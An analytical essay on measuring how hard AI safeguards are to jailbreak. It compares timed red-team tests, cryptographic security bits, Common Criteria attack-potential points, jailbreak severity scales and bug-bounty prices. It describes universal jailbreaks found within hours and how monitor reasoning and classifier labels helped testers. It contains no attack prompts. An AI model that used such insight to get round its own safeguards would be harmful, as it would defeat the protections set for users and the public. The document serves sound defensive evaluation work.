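The deadlines come before a capable quantum computer exists because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once he has one. Executive Order 14412 gives this as one of its reasons (reproduced in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412*, 2026). Moody and colleagues' rule is that if data must stay secret for *X* years, replacing the encryption takes *Y* years and a capable quantum computer is *Z* years away, the owner must start before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*. With invented values of 10, 8 and 15 years, the owner is already three years late.

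Signatures used to log in to a system need a smaller margin because they have to hold only at the moment of login. A forger in 2040 cannot go back and log in to a system in 2026. An AI safeguard is closer to this case. An attacker who finds a jailbreak in 2030 gains nothing from the requests that a model refused in 2026, though he can ask again if the model and its safeguards are still in use. The margin therefore has to last until the developer has finished replacing them.

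Estimates of *Z* are changing quickly. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* summarises a May 2026 report by Project Eleven on the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key. The estimate was 20 million in 2021. In March 2026 a Google team lowered it to under 500,000, and another group, using a neutral-atom design, estimated about 10,000.

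The journal assigns all of these figures to RSA, but Google's may concern elliptic curves, and a qubit count is hard to interpret without the running time and error rate. Current machines cannot carry out the attack. But if the estimates are roughly right, the number of qubits required fell by a factor of at least 40 in five years, without anyone breaking a real key. Coker adds that technology companies such as Microsoft have warned that a machine capable of the attack could exist within about five years.

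Security bits work poorly for measuring resistance to quantum computers. Moody and colleagues explain that nobody can predict the cost, speed and memory of future quantum computers well enough to count an attacker's operations meaningfully. NIST therefore relies on comparison, sorting quantum-resistant methods into categories that each have a minimum strength set by a well-understood algorithm. A method in Category 5, for example, should be at least as hard to break as AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key.

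### Whether AI safeguards could have a level in bits

An attacker's effort against an AI model can easily be expressed in bits. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 queries to find, the safeguard has a level of about 10 bits. But the number would mean much less than it does for a cipher, because a cipher's design is public, attackers repeat an operation that anyone can count, experts have attacked the design openly for decades, and the margin is wide.

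Cryptographers publish their ciphers and keep only the key secret. If a key leaks, the owner can restore the cipher's strength by picking a new one. AI developers usually keep the details of their classifiers private, and they have no key to replace if those details leak. Some of the measured effort may therefore go into learning how the safeguard behaves, and an attacker could skip that work if a former employee talks or somebody publishes a description. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by giving some testers the details, as people who test safes are given the drawings, and reporting their results separately from those of testers who started without them.

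It is harder to find an equivalent of the cryptographic operation for attacks on AI models. Each DES key takes the same work to try, and a key that is wrong by a single bit gives the attacker no hint that he is close. Queries to an AI model vary in effort, and the attacker can learn from one what to try next. Doubling the number of possible wordings therefore does not double his work, and a developer cannot use a count of queries to calculate how much work a longer or cleverer search would take.

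AI safeguards most obviously lack decades of open attack. DES had been public for 21 years before EFF built its machine, and trying every key was still the practical way to break it. Researchers have studied jailbreaks of modern chatbots for only a few years, and developers replace their models and classifiers so often that much of this experience concerns systems no longer in use. Some of it carries over, because new safeguards often resemble old ones. But SIKE was broken in an hour after its basic design had been studied for eleven years, far longer than any current classifier, so it would be risky to rely too heavily on that experience.

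The last condition is a margin for better attacks. SHA-1 lost about 17 bits of security, which cut the work needed to attack it by a factor of about 100,000. If a better method did the same to a safeguard that takes 40 hours to break, the next attacker would need about 1.4 seconds. A cipher designer can prepare for such a loss by adding bits, which creates almost no extra work for legitimate users. An AI developer has no comparable way to add margin. It can make a classifier stricter, but the classifier will then block more harmless requests, and nobody knows how many hours each increase in strictness adds to an attack.

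Cryptography's advantage is one of degree, however. No one has proved that breaking a standard cipher takes as many operations as its rating implies, apart from a few special schemes such as encryption with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. The rating reflects the number of operations in the best attack found so far. It deserves trust because many capable people have looked for a better one, published their attempts and mostly failed, under rules that let others check the count. A developer who wants to rate an AI safeguard has to collect the same kind of evidence on a much smaller scale.

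## Timing expert attackers

The most direct way to measure attacker effort is to hire skilled people to attack the safeguard and time them, as testers of physical safes do. Each step of the procedure affects the measured time, so a developer who leaves a step vague can easily make a safeguard look much stronger or weaker than it is.

### Setting up the test

The developer first has to recruit testers, usually specialists in jailbreaking, even when the claim concerns novices. If an expert needs 40 hours, a novice will presumably need longer, so the expert's time serves as a lower limit on the novice's. The jailbreaking specialists may know little biology, so the developer also needs subject experts to grade the answers.

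Experienced testers have done much of their learning before timing starts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations. OpenAI chose organisations that had worked on many of its earlier launches, because they already knew its safeguards and had developed their techniques over the years. Their experience helps a developer find as many weaknesses as possible in a month, but the test record should state how much each tester has worked on the developer's earlier models.

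The briefing needs to tell testers, based on the effort claim, which questions they must get answered, how the graders will judge the answers, and whether they may use published jailbreaks and automated tools. If the developer asks for original methods only, testers will spend hours on work that a real attacker could skip by searching the web.

The experts' accounts should work like a real attacker's, including being subject to bans. If a developer turns off bans so the experts can find more holes in the time available, it has to count the blocked requests and estimate how many accounts a real attacker would have lost to bans.

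How testers are paid also affects how long they spend on an attack. Those who earn only an hourly rate have no reason to hurry, while those who earn only a fee for success, as in a prize competition, may give up early on a hard system. A developer can address both problems by paying an hourly rate plus a bonus for success that shrinks over time.

Most of the work in jailbreaking is thinking, so unlike people who test safes, red teamers should count the time they spend reading, planning and practising on other models. They should log unattended computer time separately. They should also record when they got a working jailbreak and how long they then took to get the remaining answers, to separate the effort of finding the jailbreak from that of reusing it. If six testers share ideas as they go, the developer has one result for a team of six, not six independent results.

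The developer must define success before the test begins. In the GPT-5.6 tests, a universal jailbreak had to produce forbidden answers on several examples. OpenAI graded the answers with separate rules for biology and hacking, then tried the jailbreaks that passed on longer hacking tasks. A developer that uses two tests like this should record how long attackers take to pass each one, because a jailbreak that passes the first may fail the second.

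### Fixed-time and open-ended tests

An open-ended test runs until every tester succeeds, so it records a time for each of them. But nobody can budget for it, and against a strong safeguard it may never end. A fixed-time test stops at a limit the organiser sets in advance, so its cost is predictable, and buyers can compare products that were tested for the same number of days. But when a tester fails, the organiser learns only that the tester needed more time than the limit allowed.

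The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), applies the fixed-time approach to certifying digital products under the European Union's Cybersecurity Act. The developer of a certification scheme first assesses the risks in the scheme's field and decides how strong an attacker a product must withstand at each of three assurance levels. The developer then selects the evaluation tasks and sets their parameters, such as the number of days for each. The highest assurance level requires penetration testing.

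The standard has four levels of attacker strength and warns that a fixed-time scheme probably can't deal with the upper two. To match such attackers, evaluators would probably need detailed documentation of the product. The same applies to AI safeguards. A well-funded group may spend months working out how a classifier behaves, and testers with only a week can partly make up for the lack of time if the developer tells them how it behaves.

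Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get only five days. A tester working 40 hours a week would have 200 hours in five weeks but only 40 in five days. A safeguard that takes a typical expert 60 hours to break will probably fail the longer test but survive the shorter one.

The organiser should keep to the time limit, whatever it is. If testers may stop whenever they feel stuck, those who stop early will mostly be the ones furthest from success. The usual statistical methods assume that testers who stop are no further from success than those who continue, so these methods would underestimate the effort needed to defeat the safeguards.

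### Testers who do not get in

Suppose six experts attack a system independently, with a limit of 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 hours, and the other two run out of time. Statisticians call the last two results censored, because we know only that those experts would have needed more than 40 hours.

The average time is 7 hours if the two failures are ignored and 18 hours if they are treated as successes at 40 hours. Both figures are too low. The median avoids this problem. The third tester got in at 8 hours and the fourth at 12, so the median is between 8 and 12 hours however long the two who failed would have taken.

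Estimating the mean requires an assumption about what would have happened after 40 hours. The simplest is a constant hazard rate. The best estimate of the mean is then the total number of hours worked, including those of the testers who failed, divided by the number of successes:

(3 + 5 + 8 + 12 + 40 + 40) ÷ 4 = 108 ÷ 4 = 27 hours.

This model can also predict what a larger group would do. Twenty attackers of the same skill who each spend 3 hours put in 60 hours between them, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

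1 − exp(−60/27) ≈ 89%.

An expert attacker would probably break the system within an afternoon, although the median tester needed at least 8 hours. The table shows that the 89% figure is much less certain than it looks.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one of 20 attackers succeeds within 3 hours |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, mean of 27 hours | 89% |
| Constant rate, mean of 11 hours | More than 99% |
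| Constant rate, mean of 99 hours | 45% |
| No chance in the first 2 hours, constant rate afterwards | 57% |
| No chance in the first 3 hours | 0% |

The means of 11 and 99 hours are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, which is wide because the estimate is based on only four successes. The last two rows assume that attackers have to learn about the system before any attack can work. The data don't rule this out, because no attack succeeded before the third hour.

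The fit is also doubtful at longer times. By the twelfth hour, the six testers had worked 52 hours in total and four had succeeded, or one for every 13 hours of work. The other two then worked another 56 hours in total without success. If the mean were 27 hours, the chance of working that long without a success would be about 13%. The two testers may have been unlucky, or they may lack some skill that the other four have, in which case they might never succeed.

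If so, the mean depends heavily on when the organiser stops the test. For the same system and the same people, the same calculation would give 17 hours with a 20-hour limit and 57 hours with a 100-hour limit. A developer who publishes a fitted mean should therefore also publish the individual times and the limit.

A test in which nobody succeeds is even easier to overrate. Suppose all six experts fail within 40 hours. At 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 39% of such experts would succeed in that time, because at a 39% success rate all six would still fail about 5% of the time. To support a claim that at most 5% would succeed within 40 hours, a developer would need 59 testers, all of whom fail. Their 2,360 hours of work would cost $236,000 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

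If the hazard rate is constant, the developer could get the same evidence from six testers who each work about 390 hours without success. That would be far easier to organise, but the conclusion would depend on assuming that many hours from a few people can substitute for fewer hours from each of many people.

### Whether success comes at a constant rate

The evidence for a constant rate comes partly from an experiment, reported in *Security intrusion process* (1997), in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on this and similar experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers get to know the system and rarely break in except by luck. In the standard phase,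 they use established methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they must devise new methods, and success becomes rare again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as expected with a constant hazard rate. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the usual mathematics of reliability might apply to security. But their result supports the simple formula only for the middle of an attack. In the invented example, a learning phase would make the formula's prediction for the first 3 hours too high, and an innovative phase could explain why two testers worked so long without success.

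The students could break into the same system repeatedly, so the experiment recorded many intervals between breaches, while a test for a universal jailbreak often ends with the first success. Professional red teamers, unlike the students, have largely finished the learning phase before they start.

Holm (2014) tested the same assumption in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, using every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computer systems over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long gaps, fitted the times between intrusions better than an exponential distribution. The data cover far more systems than any experiment could, but they record calendar time instead of effort. A computer may go two years without an intrusion because it is well protected or because nobody has tried to break in. The study is therefore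 a good reason not to assume a constant rate for intrusions in general, but it cannot show which distribution fits a red team's working hours.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the time without staging an attack. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) calculate an expected time from the attacker's skill and the known vulnerabilities visible to the attacker, and apply the method to an industrial control system. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to those vulnerabilities would be a list of published jailbreaks that still work. The list could help predict how fast someone can reuse a known method, but it would be little help in predicting how long it will take to find a new one.

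### What AISI has measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the safeguards of different models by how long experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long, an increase of 5.3 bits.

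But the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The comparison is still fair from an attacker's point of view, since attackers can also use whatever is public. However, the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding the weakness. If the new jailbreak became public before the developer fixed it, breaking the second model might also take only minutes, and most of the 5.3 bits would be gone.

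The "40 times" ratio is also imprecise. If each figure is one expert's time and experts succeed at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of mean times runs from about 1 to 1,600. There is still good reason to believe the second model was harder to break, because AISI links the improvement to specific changes by several companies, such as better safety training, additional monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

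Attackers have also improved. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies said that his AISI team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders made progress. With its earlier methods, the team might have needed much more than 7 hours for the second model, so the ratio may understate how much the safeguards improved.

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" but used it for two other comparisons, which the table shows alongside the 40-fold rise. The bits are calculated from his rounded times.

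| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 5.3 bits |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | About 4.9 bits |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 3.3 bits |

The time experts need to jailbreak a single model varies between kinds of harm almost as much as it varies between the two models released six months apart. A developer that tests only biological misuse could therefore overstate how hard its model is to jailbreak for other harms by a factor of 30. AISI explains that some monitoring programs look for only one kind of misuse, and that developers can block a subject more strictly if it has few harmless uses. Protection is also uneven within a single subject, and some models answered certain harmful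 requests without any jailbreak.

Attackers needed very little time to break models with published weights, because the safeguards are easy to remove and the developer can't repair copies that other people hold.

In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will take attackers hours longer to break just because it is more capable.

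AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. Whether experts can break a model is therefore no longer a useful way to compare models, but the time they need still varies widely.

In 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which also worked when the model carried out multi-step tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak succeeded on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test.

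Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse. However, he did not say whether those harms included hacking, and the two tests may have defined success differently. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore apply only to the version that AISI broke.

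### How much inside access matters

The tests of GPT-5.6 led to a dispute over how to interpret the time experts take to find a jailbreak. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover them. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

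OpenAI points out that the testers had help that real attackers lack. They had the exact wording of the policy used by the program that monitors conversations, could read that program's reasoning, and immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The four private organisations had similar access to the monitor's reasoning and the labels.

A tester who sees the labels and the monitor's reasoning has a substantial advantage, because he can find out after every attempt which part of the system blocked his request and whether his last change brought him closer. An outsider may not be able to tell, so AISI's hours probably underestimate the time an equally skilled outsider would need.

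But they don't show that an outsider would need very long. AISI had limited time, while a determined group could work for months and learn much of the same by trial and error. The warning in EN 17640 about strong attackers applies here too.

AISI's success in repeated rounds of testing is harder to explain by access alone. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI found new ones each time and expects to find similar ones with further testing. Blocking a jailbreak helps because it forces an attacker who relied on it to start again. But if finding the next one also takes an expert only hours, the fixes have added little to the effort required, at least for someone with this much access.

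OpenAI could measure the effect of inside access by giving a second group of equally experienced testers ordinary accounts and the same goal. If the second group took about as long as the first, inside access would not explain the first group's short times. If it took 50 times as long, OpenAI could reasonably claim that its safeguards are much stronger against outsiders, at least while the details stay private.

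## Scoring an attack in points: time, expertise, knowledge and equipment

Laboratories that certify security products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, give each successful attack a score called its attack potential. The score is based on the attacker's time, skill, inside information and equipment. A higher score means the attack requires more from the attacker, so the product is stronger.

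The current methodology, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), adds up points for five factors. Laboratories have had to use it for new evaluations since July 2024, with one exception that lasts until the end of 2026, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
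| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Expertise means general skill with the type of product and the ways to attack it. Knowledge of the product means information about its design, and the attacker scores more points for information that the developer guards more closely. Partners may see restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know critical information. The window of opportunity covers how long the attack requires access to the product and how many copies it uses up. The window counts as easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if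 it needs at least a month or at least 100 copies.

One example in the methodology is a computer terminal with a four-digit PIN. The PIN cannot repeat a digit or be a run such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible PINs. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average to find the right one. A layman with no special equipment can do this within a week at an unguarded terminal, so the attack scores 1 point.

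A developer seeks certification at one of five levels of vulnerability assessment. Whether the product passes depends on the successful attack with the lowest score.

| Lowest score of a successful attack | Attack potential required | Product resists attackers up to | Levels it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
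| 20–24 | High | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | 1 to 5 |

If evaluators find an attack that scores 21 points, for example, the product fails at level 5 but can still pass at level 4. A certificate at level 5 means that evaluators who had the design documents and the product's implementation searched methodically and found no successful attack that scored below 25. They may have found weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could use, which they list in their report.

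### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general methodology gives an attack a single score, but the smartcard industry, whose products include bank cards, splits the score in two. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the EU's version of the rules, which was not yet legally binding when the document was published.

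Identification is the effort to create the attack and show once that it works, including building any equipment. Exploitation is the effort to repeat it on another card, assuming a different person does so by following step-by-step instructions from the first attacker. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which ENISA adapted, calls this the worst case, because rival criminal gangs may not share what they learn.

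Evaluators score the two phases of an attack separately because people who rely on the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes once somebody has published the instructions. They then add the scores because the two phases together make up the complete attack. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

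Suppose an expert spends six weeks finding a universal jailbreak. She loses 20 accounts to bans, writes her own attack software, and has read a description of the classifier that the developer shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement. A novice then follows her published instructions on a laptop and gets answers within an hour. For comparison, suppose a proficient attacker takes three weeks to apply a known laboratory method to a new model of smartcard, and another proficient attacker with the same equipment then needs three days for each further card. The points for both hypothetical cases come from the smartcard table, with accounts counted as cards.

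| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Copying the jailbreak | Finding the card attack | Repeating the card attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts or cards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** | **2** | **8** | **10** |

Both attacks score 18, so the AI model and the card would both be rated Basic. But the novice's 2 points are just for having a computer, while the second card attacker still needs a laboratory and some training. A gang needs 300 days of work to break into 100 cards, whereas 100 novices need less than an hour each.

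Adding the two scores could even put the model in the top band. A team of experts in several fields (7 points) who worked for more than a month (5) with the developer's most closely guarded design information (9), more than 100 accounts (3) and bespoke equipment (5) would score 29 for finding the jailbreak. The novice's 2 points would bring the total to 31, the threshold for High, even though he could now get his answers within an hour.

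The smartcard rules partly allow for this problem. If the first attack reveals a secret master key that all the cards share, exploitation gets no points, because the instructions already contain the key. A universal jailbreak is much like such a key. However, evaluators add the exploitation score to the identification score, so a product can still get a good rating if the attack was hard to discover. A developer who scores jailbreaks this way should therefore publish the two scores separately and use the exploitation score to judge the risk from people who copy a published attack.

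### Applying the factors to AI

Elapsed time is the easiest factor to apply to AI safeguards, but its scoring steps are too coarse. The AI Security Institute measured attack times of 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another. Both times score 0 in the general table. In the smartcard table they score 0 and 1 for identification, so a 40-fold increase in time adds only one point.

A scale for jailbreaks would also need a rule for counting the time a program runs unattended. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers devices such as the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, divides unattended time by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight.

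The expertise levels in the smartcard rules fit attacks on AI safeguards well. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, while an expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones. This is roughly the difference between someone who tries published jailbreaks and someone who invents them. The highest level requires experts in strictly different fields, which would suit an attack that needs both a jailbreaker and a biologist.

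Window of opportunity could be measured by the number of accounts and queries an attacker needs. The smartcard table counts the cards an attacker needs, partly because some attacks destroy them, and a banned account is like a destroyed card. But accounts may be far easier to replace. The rules treat an attack as impractical if developing it takes 2,000 cards, and the threshold is lower for products made in small numbers. If an AI developer doesn't check identities, a script might open 2,000 accounts cheaply. The points would have to reflect how hard each account is to get as well as how many the attacker needs.

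The general methodology also treats an attack as unexploitable if it takes two weeks and the key it targets changes every week. A developer who updates a classifier weekly could make a similar argument, but only if each update forces the attacker to start again.

The points given for knowledge of the product could instead be given for knowledge of the classifier. Anything in a published system card would count as public, policy wording that the developer shows to outside testers as restricted, and the classifier's weights as critical. Attackers can also learn by trial and error, so evaluators could borrow a rule from ENISA's scheme for security boxes that requires anyone who gives points for critical information to explain why an attacker couldn't replace it with time and expertise.

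The smartcard rules would also help with the dispute over inside access in the GPT-5.6 tests. To speed up testing, a developer may give evaluators "open samples", such as cards that let them run their own code. The evaluators then rate the attack both with and without the sample. They add a maximum of 9 points to the rating with the sample, depending on how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute could likewise score each jailbreak with and without inside access, though the score without it would be an estimate unless somebody tested it.

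Equipment is the least useful factor for scoring attacks on AI. In the smartcard scheme, equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard and anything over €200,000 is bespoke. A jailbreaker often needs only an ordinary computer. She may write elaborate software to find the jailbreak, but others can copy it for free, and the smartcard rules don't count such software again in the exploitation phase.

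### Whether the points can be added

In the general table, a layman who works for three months scores 10 points, the same as an expert who works for one month, although extra time may not make up for a lack of skill. RAND's attacker classes avoid this problem by listing people, time and money separately.

The relative weight of the factors also differs from table to table. An expert's skill in finding an attack is worth 6 points in the general table, 5 for smartcards and 2 for security boxes. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven", that they may need adjusting for different products and that attackers can partly substitute one factor for another.

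The choice of table greatly affects the result for the invented jailbreak. Under the general methodology, the expert's six weeks score 7, her skill 6, the restricted information 3 and her software 4. Because she needed access for more than a month, the window of opportunity adds 10. The total is 30, so the model would resist High attackers, whereas under the smartcard table it resists only Basic ones. Neither table was written for AI, and a developer who could choose between them would prefer the general methodology because it gives the model a higher rating.

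Adding points would be easier to defend if they were logarithms, like security bits, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The identification points for time on smartcards are close to logarithmic. The first three steps each multiply the time by between 4.5 and 8, if a day is 8 working hours, a week 40 and a month 180, as in the rules for security boxes. But in the general table, each extra month between the first and the fourth adds 3 points. Going from one month to two therefore adds as many points as going from three to four, even though it doubles the work instead of increasing it by a third.

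Ruiz Gualda (2009) made a more practical criticism in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*. The methodology of the time did not expect evaluators at the two lowest levels to know specific conference papers or detailed university theses, even though real attackers could read them. He concluded that evaluators should keep up with public knowledge and that the scores should match attacks "in the street".

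An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, some working jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes. An evaluator who didn't know about them could score an attack several points too high by counting expertise and time that a real attacker would not need.

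Defenders of the smartcard scheme can reply that the points don't have to come from a formula, because experts calibrate them against real attacks. Joint Interpretation Library drew on experience from smartcard evaluations and two expert groups, one devoted to hardware attacks. A developer may challenge a score before certification, and if the developer and laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides. ENISA expects to revise the tables as equipment becomes cheaper and more widely available.

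The experts also decide when a new type of attack is mature, after which the time and expertise spent developing it no longer add points. If they applied this rule to the invented jailbreak and it worked on a later model, its score on that model could fall from 18 to 8, which is too low for any rating.

This is a good defence of using the scores to compare smartcards, since the same groups apply the same rules to similar products year after year. It doesn't show that 18 points represent a particular amount of effort. It also can't yet support a points table for jailbreaks, because no comparable group has agreed on scores for a large collection of real jailbreaks.

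### Severity scales for jailbreaks

Companies have begun to score jailbreaks, though mostly to decide how urgently to respond. The main scoring proposal followed a dispute in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access.

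When Anthropic brought the model back on 30 June, it proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. Anthropic has since published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and adds scores for four factors:

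- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. If the gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the jailbreak works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

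The last two correspond roughly to exploitation and identification, except that here a high score means low effort. Publishing a jailbreak also raises its discoverability score, because anyone can then look it up.

But the draft's total includes harm as well as different kinds of effort. A well-known jailbreak that offers little could get the same total as a secret one that offers a great deal. Anthropic reduces this risk by treating the total as a minimum. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

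The same jailbreak can also get a different score at a later date. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. A rating may therefore fall only because attackers have better tools elsewhere, even if the safeguard is as easy to break as before.

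0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a different score, which 0DIN uses in its bug bounty for AI models:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*).

Here *BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, *BM* the share of tested models, *RT* the share of tested subjects and *FD* the average quality of the successful answers. With invented values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 7.5. The formula has no term for effort, so the score would be the same whether the jailbreak took an afternoon or six months to find.

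General-purpose scales for software flaws include some measures of effort, but they may not separate one jailbreak from another. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied one such scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals. Two of these jailbreaks scored 6.5 and 8.2 out of 10 because they differed in estimated impact. Their entries for effort were the same, including low attack complexity and no need for special privileges.

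Any of these scales also needs someone to settle disagreements. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI developers listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide for themselves how soon to update their safeguards. A smartcard maker can also contest a score, but the certification body makes the final decision.

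## Using prizes and market prices as evidence of strength

A developer can avoid arguments over points by offering money for a break and seeing whether anyone claims it. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating software this way, by its cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. He thought that developers neglected security because customers couldn't compare it between products, and that a price would let them do so. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) credits his thesis with the term "market price of vulnerability" for this kind of measure.

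### How a reward becomes a rating

A claimed reward sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a program. Suppose a tester sells a working attack for $5,000. Schechter assumes that a criminal could have bought it from the same tester at the same price, so breaking the program costs at most $5,000 and probably less.

The developer can set a lower limit on the cost to break the system by offering $5,000 for every new flaw, repairing each one and waiting until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than $5,000 would have a reason to look for it, and to report it rather than sell it to a criminal for less. Schechter concludes that the cost to break is then at least $5,000. His early example is RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys and so gave customers a reassuring lower limit.

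A developer who starts with too high a reward overpays for many easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising it. In an invented example, three testers could find the same flaw at costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $9,000. The first tester might wait for a higher reward, but not beyond $5,000, because the second tester could then claim it. The developer therefore pays between $3,000 and $5,000, which is a fair estimate of the lowest cost of finding the flaw.

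Schechter noticed two weak points himself. The first is that a tester might sell the same flaw to several buyers, each of whom pays less than the reward. He replies that one of those buyers could then report the flaw, collect the reward and keep the difference, as long as the developer accepts anonymous reports. The second is that attacks can be reused, so a system that costs $1,000 to break protects $100 only if the thief can't use the attack ten times or more. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, by Schechter and Smith, examines thieves who use one flaw against many installations of the same product. Jailbreaks are an extreme case of this. Someone who sells a jailbreak that cost $20,000 to 100 people for $500 each makes a profit of $30,000.

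The lower limit also holds only if the developer has fixed every known flaw, which is harder with AI safeguards than with most software. If hunters can still find new jailbreaks after every round of fixes, as in the GPT-5.6 tests, the reports may stop only when hunters lose interest.

*A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compares four kinds of market: prizes, brokers who gather information about flaws and pass it to their clients, exploit derivatives, and insurance against computer attacks. An exploit derivative is a bet on a security event, such as a contract that pays $100 if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak for a certain model by the end of the year. If the contract trades at $30, traders think the chance is roughly 30%. That chance depends on how many people try as well as on how hard the model is to break, and an insurance premium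 also depends on the expected damage. Prizes and brokers' prices are therefore closer to a measure of effort.

### Why a prize may go unclaimed

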